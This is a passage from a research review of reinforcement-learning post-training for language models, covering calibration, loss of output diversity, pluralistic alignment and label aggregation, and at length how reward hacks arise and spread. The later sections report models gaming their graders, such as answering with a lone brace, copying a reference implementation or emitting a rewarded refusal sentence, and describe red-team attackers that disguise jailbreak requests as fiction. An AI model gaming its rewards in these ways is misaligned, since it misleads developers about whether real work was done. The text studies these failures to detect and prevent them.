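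With right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes only the length of the average update for a prompt. Here it changes the direction, because the spread of rewards depends on which outcome occurs. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) omits the division for this reason when it rewards stated confidence.

Bereket and Leskovec attribute the miscalibration to bias, and their results fit this explanation. PPO and RLOO estimate advantages differently, probably with different amounts of noise, yet both produced well-calibrated models. Clipping made no difference to calibration, although it had a large effect on entropy in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments. But Bereket and Leskovec did not measure gradient variance, and none of these calibration studies varied it while keeping the average update fixed.

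### Whether calibration and diversity fall together

Maximizing accuracy can damage both diversity and calibration, as in the example where a model moves from 60% to 100% on one answer. *The Alignment Paradox* fits this pattern, since entropy fell at the same stages where confident errors grew. Olmo 3's results on TruthfulQA also fit, since Think lost 79% of its semantic diversity without becoming more accurate.

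*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from Llama 2's chat model than from its base model. A chat model can therefore look certain when asked the same wording repeatedly, yet give a different answer when the question is reworded.

Diversity can also fall while calibration stays good or improves. On GSM8K, Think's answers to each problem became nearly identical, but they were right 93% of the time, so high confidence was mostly justified. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on the same problems. The models' most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Concentrating the samples on that answer would have improved calibration. In Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting task, the ideal policy has no diversity, because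 it always states the true probability.

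## What lost diversity means for representing people who disagree

On questions where people's values differ, a model can be calibrated to the share of people who hold each view instead of to how often each answer is right. No fact settles whether a city should ban cars from its centre, for example, but if 70% of residents support a ban, a model calibrated in this sense argues for one 70% of the time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this distributional pluralism and distinguishes it from Overton pluralism and steerable pluralism, both of which a narrow policy may still achieve.

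### Three kinds of pluralism

An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, across several responses or in one combined response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a perspective on request, such as that of a religious tradition. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

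Concentrated outputs directly damage distributional pluralism, because a model that always gives the majority view cannot match the distribution of views in a divided population. Overton pluralism can survive, because one answer can present several views. A model that always gives the same answer to a question about a ban has zero entropy, but that answer can still include the case for and against. Olmo 3's 78% drop in semantic diversity on prompts about values could therefore mean either that the model stopped expressing minority views or that it learned to put several views into one balanced answer.

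Steerability depends on how a policy responds to a change in the prompt, so a policy could give a narrow range of answers to every prompt and still be easy to steer. But post-training often reduces both diversity and steerability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples from a source, often one person's survey answers or ratings, and tested how well they predicted the next one. Across 76 comparisons in three model families, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their pretrained versions in 35 cases and more accurate in 7. On eight tests of general ability, instruction tuning helped more often than it hurt, so the models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

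Post-training also reduces distributional pluralism, which is how closely a model's distribution of answers matches a population's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers and national survey results, with zero meaning that the two distributions are identical. For the United States, post-training raised the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance increased for every model and country they tested, though only slightly in some cases.

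### Majority votes and contested labels

Some minority views disappear before the policy starts training. Developers often ask several annotators to judge the same pair of responses and, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes, the standard practice is to keep only the majority's choice. Discarding the minority's choices also makes the gradient less noisy, so this is the most direct link between low variance and lost minority views.

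Suppose that 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and five randomly chosen annotators judge the pair. The probability that at least three of them choose A is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

A label that favours A with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The majority vote therefore reduces the variance from 0.21 to 0.14 but moves the recorded split from 70/30 to 84/16. The table compares the majority vote with other ways to use the annotators' judgements.

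| Label recorded | Average support for A | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 70% | 0.21 |
| Majority choice of five | 84% | 0.14 |
| Choice of five, unanimous pairs only | 99% | 0.01 |
| Share of the five who chose A | 70% | 0.04 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs discards 83% of the data and almost eliminates the minority view. Taking a majority vote also biases the data against the minority. Recording the share of votes avoids that bias because it leaves the average unchanged, and it reduces the variance far more than a majority vote does.

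Even if the labels keep every vote, the policy may not reflect them, because a low β exaggerates the split. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the original split leads to odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of A, and the majority vote raises them to 13 million to 1, so response B practically disappears in both cases. Reward models can also fail to learn the split. *Diverging Preferences* reports that reward models trained on every annotator's labels still gave contested pairs reward gaps similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed.

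Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested several ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The team made five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used DPO to train seven models on each.

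| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. But some of their comparisons also change the amount of data. The full set contains about three times as many ratings as a set with one per response, and requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the responses. The comparison between average and majority ratings is fairer, and averaging did better, but this may not be because it preserved minority views. Using only the first rater also preserves the split of opinion on average, and it did no better than majority voting, so averaging may have helped mainly by reducing noise. The team also tested the models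 at temperature zero, which removes random variation, so the experiment could not measure how diverse each model's outputs were.

Forcing people to choose one response can hide agreement as well as disagreement. Annotators for *Hidden Consensus* (2026) could select several responses, and across 321 judgements they most often did. Keeping only the most popular response sometimes discarded others that most people had also supported. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some samples unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about those objections.

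The case for cleaning labels is that some disagreement is error. If the 30% who chose B had misread the responses, the majority vote would raise the share of correct labels from 70% to 84%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps or reverses labels based on two reward models. Human judgements agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. This is good evidence that the filter corrects mistakes, but a reversed minority opinion could look like a corrected mistake to a checker who shares the majority's view.

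Developers also have a reason to drop pairs whose two responses have similar scores. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 with 5,000 pairs that had large score gaps than with 5,000 that had small ones. Dropping pairs with small gaps will also remove any contested pairs whose scores are close, though a small gap may instead mean that everyone finds the two responses about equally good. To train a reward model on a minority's preferences, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes discarding pairs on which the minority agrees with a general reward model and keeping those on which they differ.

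### Views that annotators never see

Even a complete record of votes cannot reveal support for a view that none of the responses express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose between responses that reflected different values. The main analysis placed people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

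Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English responses of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive. They matched only 41% of people's scores. When a model generated four responses independently, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one that emphasized security. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised those figures to 60% and 53%. A higher sampling temperature did not reliably widen the range of values.

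Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They tested whether it helps models learn less common values. For each value, a judge model picked the response that expressed it better, and the team trained two Llama models on those choices. Models trained on independently sampled responses beat the originals about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated responses from one model won about 70% to 90% of the time.

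These experiments trained a model on one value at a time, so they show that models can learn a neglected view, but not that one model can express several views in the right proportions. To support work on that problem, the team released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same question.

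### Training for a divided population

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), an early attempt to protect minorities during training, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues first showed how a single reward model fails when two groups want different things. With equal numbers of annotators in each group, the reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

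MaxMin sorts annotators into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. At every training step, it improves the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. The team tested it on Tulu2-7B with annotators simulated by GPT-4, and measured how often each group's preferences favoured the new policy over the original model. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the policy trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one mix of majority and minority preferences won 55% of comparisons for the majority and 45% for the minority, while the MaxMin policy won 57% for both.

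A policy that treats groups equally does not necessarily match the population. Suppose each of two groups gives a reward of 1 to its preferred response and 0 to the other's. A policy maximizes the lower of the two average rewards, which is MaxMin's objective, by giving each response half the time, whether the population is split 50/50 or 90/10. When the groups' preferences are compatible, the policy may not need to vary at all. In a smaller test with GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced short positive reviews.

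Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, tried to preserve the split itself. They gave the two parts of the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model, separate strengths, α and β:

maximize E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

Setting α equal to β gives the usual objective. If a fraction p of people prefer one of two responses, its probability in the target distribution is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). With α = 1 and a reference model that favours neither response, each response's probability equals the fraction of people who prefer it.

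Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with a version of DPO based on this objective. They then generated 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had a judge model score how strongly each response agreed with the statement. With α twice as large as β, the scores varied more than with ordinary DPO. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.4 produced a similar spread but made the text much less coherent. They did not compare the scores with any population's opinions. They used β = 0.1, so α was 0.2. At that α, the target would still turn a 70/30 split into about 99/1.

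Performance was best at values of α between β and 1. Higher values increased diversity but lowered quality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may be one reason. Annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, giving extra weight to the majority would correct some mistakes. The trade-off also appeared in mathematics, where raising α to 1.1 times β increased the chance of solving a hard GSM8K problem in 128 attempts from 49% to 58% but lowered single-attempt accuracy on medium problems from 9.0% to 5.8%.

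Spectrum Tuning trains a model on sequences that each describe a task and then list many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers or repeated draws from a random distribution. The model learns to predict each output from the earlier ones, without rewards or preference pairs. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the source's, so the model can learn a spread of answers from individual samples without anyone first reducing them to a single label.

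Sorensen, Newman and colleagues applied the method to three pretrained models. The table shows how far the models' answers were from people's (lower is better) on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions that the team did not train on.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
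| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched people's answers better than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. These comparisons are stronger evidence of distributional pluralism than a rise in entropy, because they test the models against actual distributions of answers. Spectrum Tuning also raised the share of probability on valid answers from about 50% to over 90%. However, the tuned models generally scored below their instruction-tuned counterparts on standard tests of ability, so the method does not yet combine a faithful spread of opinion with the performance users expect from an assistant.

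Some newer work estimates a population's opinions at inference time. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) combines different perspectives using statistics on the population's make-up, without data on its opinions. This could help where surveys do not exist, but it depends on the model simulating each group accurately. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls a similar assumption in an earlier method strong and hard to test.

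### When one answer is better

People do not want varied answers to every question. Jain and colleagues expect different views in response to a request for advice, but only one answer to a question such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. They warn that a model could misrepresent historical events if it varied its answers to factual questions. A distributionally pluralistic model, which matches the distribution of answers in a population, would also repeat a false belief 30% of the time if 30% of people held it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, which requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

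Even on matters of opinion, a model that knows nothing about the person asking will agree with more users if it always gives the majority view than if it matches the population. Suppose opinion is split 70/30. If the model always gives the majority view, 70% of users hear the view they hold. If it gives each view as often as people hold it, the figure falls to 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, but people in the minority hear their own view 30% of the time instead of never. Distributional pluralism is better suited to simulating a population or piloting a survey, two of the uses that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues propose.

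A single balanced answer may serve users better than one view chosen at random. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to include several perspectives in each response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research in which a language model helped small groups find common ground by turning their written opinions into shared statements. A model could do either of these even if its responses to a prompt barely varied. Balanced answers risk false balance, where a poorly supported view appears as credible as a well-supported one. Preference training may also discourage balanced answers, because people tend to prefer assertive ones.

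In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position. This doesn't necessarily mean that most people want balanced answers, because each score averages a person's choices over many prompts. Someone who chose traditional responses half the time and secular ones the other half would also get a balanced score.

Random variation is also a poor substitute for representing real groups. A model that chooses between two views at even odds has more entropy than a population split 70/30, but it does not match that split. A model could match the population on every question separately and still express combinations of opinions that almost nobody holds. Researchers do not always test what they set out to achieve. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that its developers presented as distributional,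 although their reported targets covered the range of views and not how common each view was.

Someone also has to choose which population to represent. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether it should consist of global users, local communities, experts or marginalized groups, and warns that a distribution can look neutral while hiding how it came about. Dividing the population into smaller groups does not remove the problem, because their members disagree too. Among Ali and colleagues' raters, agreement on toxicity within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that gave each group a single typical opinion would misrepresent many of its members.

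## What a narrower policy means for finding reward hacks

A reward hack is a response that scores highly without doing what the developer meant to reward. A policy that produces one during training may learn to repeat it. A developer who spots one, in the training logs or in a separate audit, can repair the reward. A policy that explores narrowly is less likely to produce a hack, so the policy is less likely to learn it and the developer is less likely to spot it.

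### The chance of sampling a rare hack

If each response independently has a chance p of containing a particular hack, the chance of seeing that hack at least once in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares a training run of 80,000 responses with an audit of 1,000.

| Probability of the hack | Average number in training | At least one in training | At least one in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
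| 1 in 100 | 800 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | Almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 7.7% | 0.1% |

If a hack appears in 1 in 10,000 responses, the policy will almost certainly produce it during training, but the audit will probably miss it. The audit would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of finding it. If narrowing the policy makes the hack a hundred times rarer, the policy will probably never produce it in training, but the audit will almost certainly miss it if it remains. Narrowing can also make a hack more common if the hack resembles what the policy already prefers.

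The middle row is realistic for at least one model. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or just the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, 19 of the model's 174,760 responses were of this kind, or about one in 9,200.

A few samples may not be enough for the policy to learn a hack. In a run of 76,800 responses against an exploitable judge, hacks appeared five times and the policy never learned them. Lyu and colleagues then made hacks more common by adding them to the fine-tuning data. Each hack the policy went on to learn had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. A hack that appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses would be rewarded only about eight times in a run of 80,000, unless the early rewards quickly made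 it more frequent.

Hacks took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first hack to take hold had the highest product of two rates measured before training: how often the policy produced the hack and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first hack in six runs, and the policy's frequency alone in two. In a later run, the judge would have accepted a second hack more often than the leading one, but the second never took over because the policy had narrowed to the hack it was already exploiting and no longer produced the other.

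*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also found that some hacks are much harder for a model to discover than others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings. It never began in the other two, perhaps because the rewarded features were too rare. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

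However, how often a policy hacks at the start of training does not fully determine when hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often at the start reached onset later than policies that had rarely hacked. Onset also varied between repeated runs with identical settings, so chance affects it even when the policy and the reward are the same.

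### After the first reward

Suppose a group of eight responses contains one hack, which earns a reward of 1, and seven honest failures, which earn 0. With the group mean as the baseline, the hack has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, about 0.33, which raises the hack's advantage to 2.65. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47.) The tripling comes from this rescaling, which can bias the gradient, and not from the baseline's reduction in variance.

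If five of the eight responses earn a reward, a hack among them has an advantage of only 0.375, or 0.77 after rescaling. Hacks therefore gain most on hard prompts, where few correct answers are rewarded alongside them. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that used the same judge and starting policy but prompts of different difficulty. A hack took hold only on the harder prompts in seven pairs, and only on the easier prompts in none.

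*Kevin* (2025) reports a practical case from training models to write programs for graphics processors. A smaller model often could not write a correct program, so it copied the reference implementation it was supposed to improve. These copies were probably the only responses that earned a reward, and rescaling reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a more capable model, which hacked in subtler ways until they added stricter checks.

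Anthropic's best-known study of reward hacking, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025, examines what happens after a model discovers a hack. They trained models in production coding environments and found that learning to hack there led to broader misalignment. They told the models about hacks either in the prompt or by training them beforehand on synthetic documents that mention hacks, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adopts both methods. The Anthropic study is strong evidence that a learned hack can do wider harm, but because its models did not have to find the hacks by chance, it provides little evidence about whether a narrower policy would have found one.

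Language-model agents can show a similar pattern without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

### Following a wrong reward more accurately

A lower-variance estimator estimates the gradient of the stated reward more accurately, even where that reward is mistaken. Rad and colleagues worked out when such mistakes reverse the direction of training. The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. If accepted responses earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, these rates are also the average rewards for correct and wrong responses. Training favours correct answers when the true-positive rate is higher,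 with errors mainly slowing it down, but amplifies wrong answers when the false-positive rate is higher.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly reversing some of the grader's verdicts. The training used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The model's initial accuracy was about 12.8%.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy after training |
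|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Reducing gradient variance would make the result in the last row more certain. Suppose a policy is right half the time and is trained with this grader, using the average reward as the baseline. An update based on 100 responses moves the policy towards wrong answers about 84% of the time, and an update based on 1,000 responses does so over 99.9% of the time. A noisier estimator would move the policy towards wrong answers less consistently, but it would also learn less consistently from a good grader.

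The threshold describes errors that fall at random on wrong answers, whereas a hack is a particular wrong answer that the grader accepts unusually often. A very accurate grader can therefore still be exploitable. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on hard prompts, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. A hack's acceptance rate is best compared with the average acceptance rate of the group. On hard prompts, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of responses early in training, so a 63% acceptance rate was well above average.

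Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that hacking can grow without gradient noise. They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, which let them compute the exact gradient over all 100 possible answers. For each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

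The difference arises because the problems share parameters, so each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it, and each problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, GRPO with sampled groups of eight raised the share by 66 points. This does not isolate the effect of noise, because GRPO also rescales the advantages.

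If training continues long enough on a flawed reward, the score can keep rising while the quality it was supposed to track falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gap between a learned reward and the true objective grows as optimization pressure increases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme example from a small GRPO experiment, in which the grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs. An estimator that optimizes faster will reach this point in fewer steps, unless the developer stops training sooner.

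### Group size, estimators and KL strength

Sampling more responses per prompt is a standard way to reduce gradient variance, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that it improves learning from a given number of prompts. But it can also make hacking dominant earlier, as Deng and colleagues found when they raised the number of responses from 16 to as many as 64. They suggest that extra responses make a rare hack easier to discover.

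GRPO's rescaling offers another explanation. Suppose a hack has a small probability p and nothing else earns a reward. A group of G responses will seldom contain two hacks, so the average update towards the hack is about p√(G − 1). That is 3.9p with 16 responses and 7.9p with 64. Without rescaling, it stays close to p for both sizes. Larger groups therefore change the number of draws, the average update and the variance together.

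*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing estimators directly. The researchers trained models to answer questions about images with a deliberately broken reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses. Both RLOO and GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt. A judge model classified 67% to 68% of responses as hacks after training with RLOO, compared with 48% to 53% after GRPO.

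This does not show that lower variance encourages hacking, because the two methods also scale their updates differently. If a hack earns +5 and the other seven responses earn −1, the hack's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the update towards the hack smaller in this case, but larger when the rewards are 1 and 0. The methods also apply the KL penalty in different places, and Yao and colleagues did not report gradient variance. The ranking was also not stable for every method. DAPO's hacking rate fell from 67% with a 2-billion-parameter model to 46% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

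A KL penalty can restrain hacking if the reference model rarely hacks. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), GRPO with a weak penalty drifted towards very short answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that dropping the penalty, as many recipes for verifiable rewards do, risks hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

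The penalty cannot correct a flawed reward, though. Rad and colleagues show that with a misleading grader, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing completely onto wrong answers, but the policy still gives more of them than the reference model did. The penalty can also preserve hacks that training would have removed. When each multiplication problem had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong penalty kept the share of hacks at its starting level and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

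Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the size of the gradient instead. In one of their runs, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit its judge, and the penalty prevented this. The penalty acts on the size of the average gradient, whereas variance reduction acts on the noise around it.

None of these experiments varies only the estimator or only policy entropy, so we still don't know whether lower gradient variance makes a policy more or less likely to find a hack. A clean test could sample 64 responses per prompt in every run, and compute each response's baseline from three of the others in some runs and from all 63 in the rest. The average update would start out the same in every run, but the amount of gradient noise would differ.

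### One obvious hack or many rare ones

Reward hacks are easier to find in a collapsed policy. If 90% of responses use the same trick, reading 20 of them is enough to spot it. A varied policy might have 100 different hacks, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It would hack only 1% of the time, but an audit of 1,000 responses would find about ten of the hacks and miss the other 90. However, by the time collapse exposes a flaw, the training run may already be wasted.

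The advantage also depends on the hack looking wrong. Anyone who read the outputs in Yao and colleagues' experiment would notice the refusal sentence, but a wrong product of two digits looks much like a right one. Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a grader, each of which removed the same number of errors. At the higher learning rate, true accuracy was 38 points higher with one repair than with the other, but the grader's score was at least 97% with both, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the problem.

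Fixing the obvious hack may expose another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs after blocking the hack that first took hold. In each, a different hack took over, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. A developer who wants to fix a grader before training needs to find many hacks, and a narrow policy is badly suited to finding them.

Developers can also search for reward hacks without relying on the policy being trained. In red teaming, testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and they often train another model to generate these attacks. That model can also settle on one successful attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes several earlier remedies. Hong and colleagues (2024) added a reward for novelty and called the method curiosity-driven red teaming. Rainbow Teaming searched for effective attacks of different kinds.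 At OpenAI, Beutel and colleagues (2024) rewarded attacks that differed from previous ones.

Newer work suggests that adding randomness is not enough to keep an attacker's strategies varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker trained with GRPO almost always presented its requests as scenes from a thriller or crime novel. Two methods for raising entropy made its choice of tokens more varied but did not meaningfully widen its range of strategies. Training the defending model at the same time may not prevent the narrowing either. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the defender delayed the narrowing, but attackers trained with and without those updates had converged by iteration 24.

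Rewarding differences in strategy works better. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that such a reward uncovered 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of attack and raised it on unfamiliar ones, although training collapsed completely with some settings. The attackers in both papers search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A search for reward hacks could also reward both success and difference, with success defined as finding a response that a grader wrongly accepts. A developer could then keep a low-variance estimator for training and use the separate search to explore.
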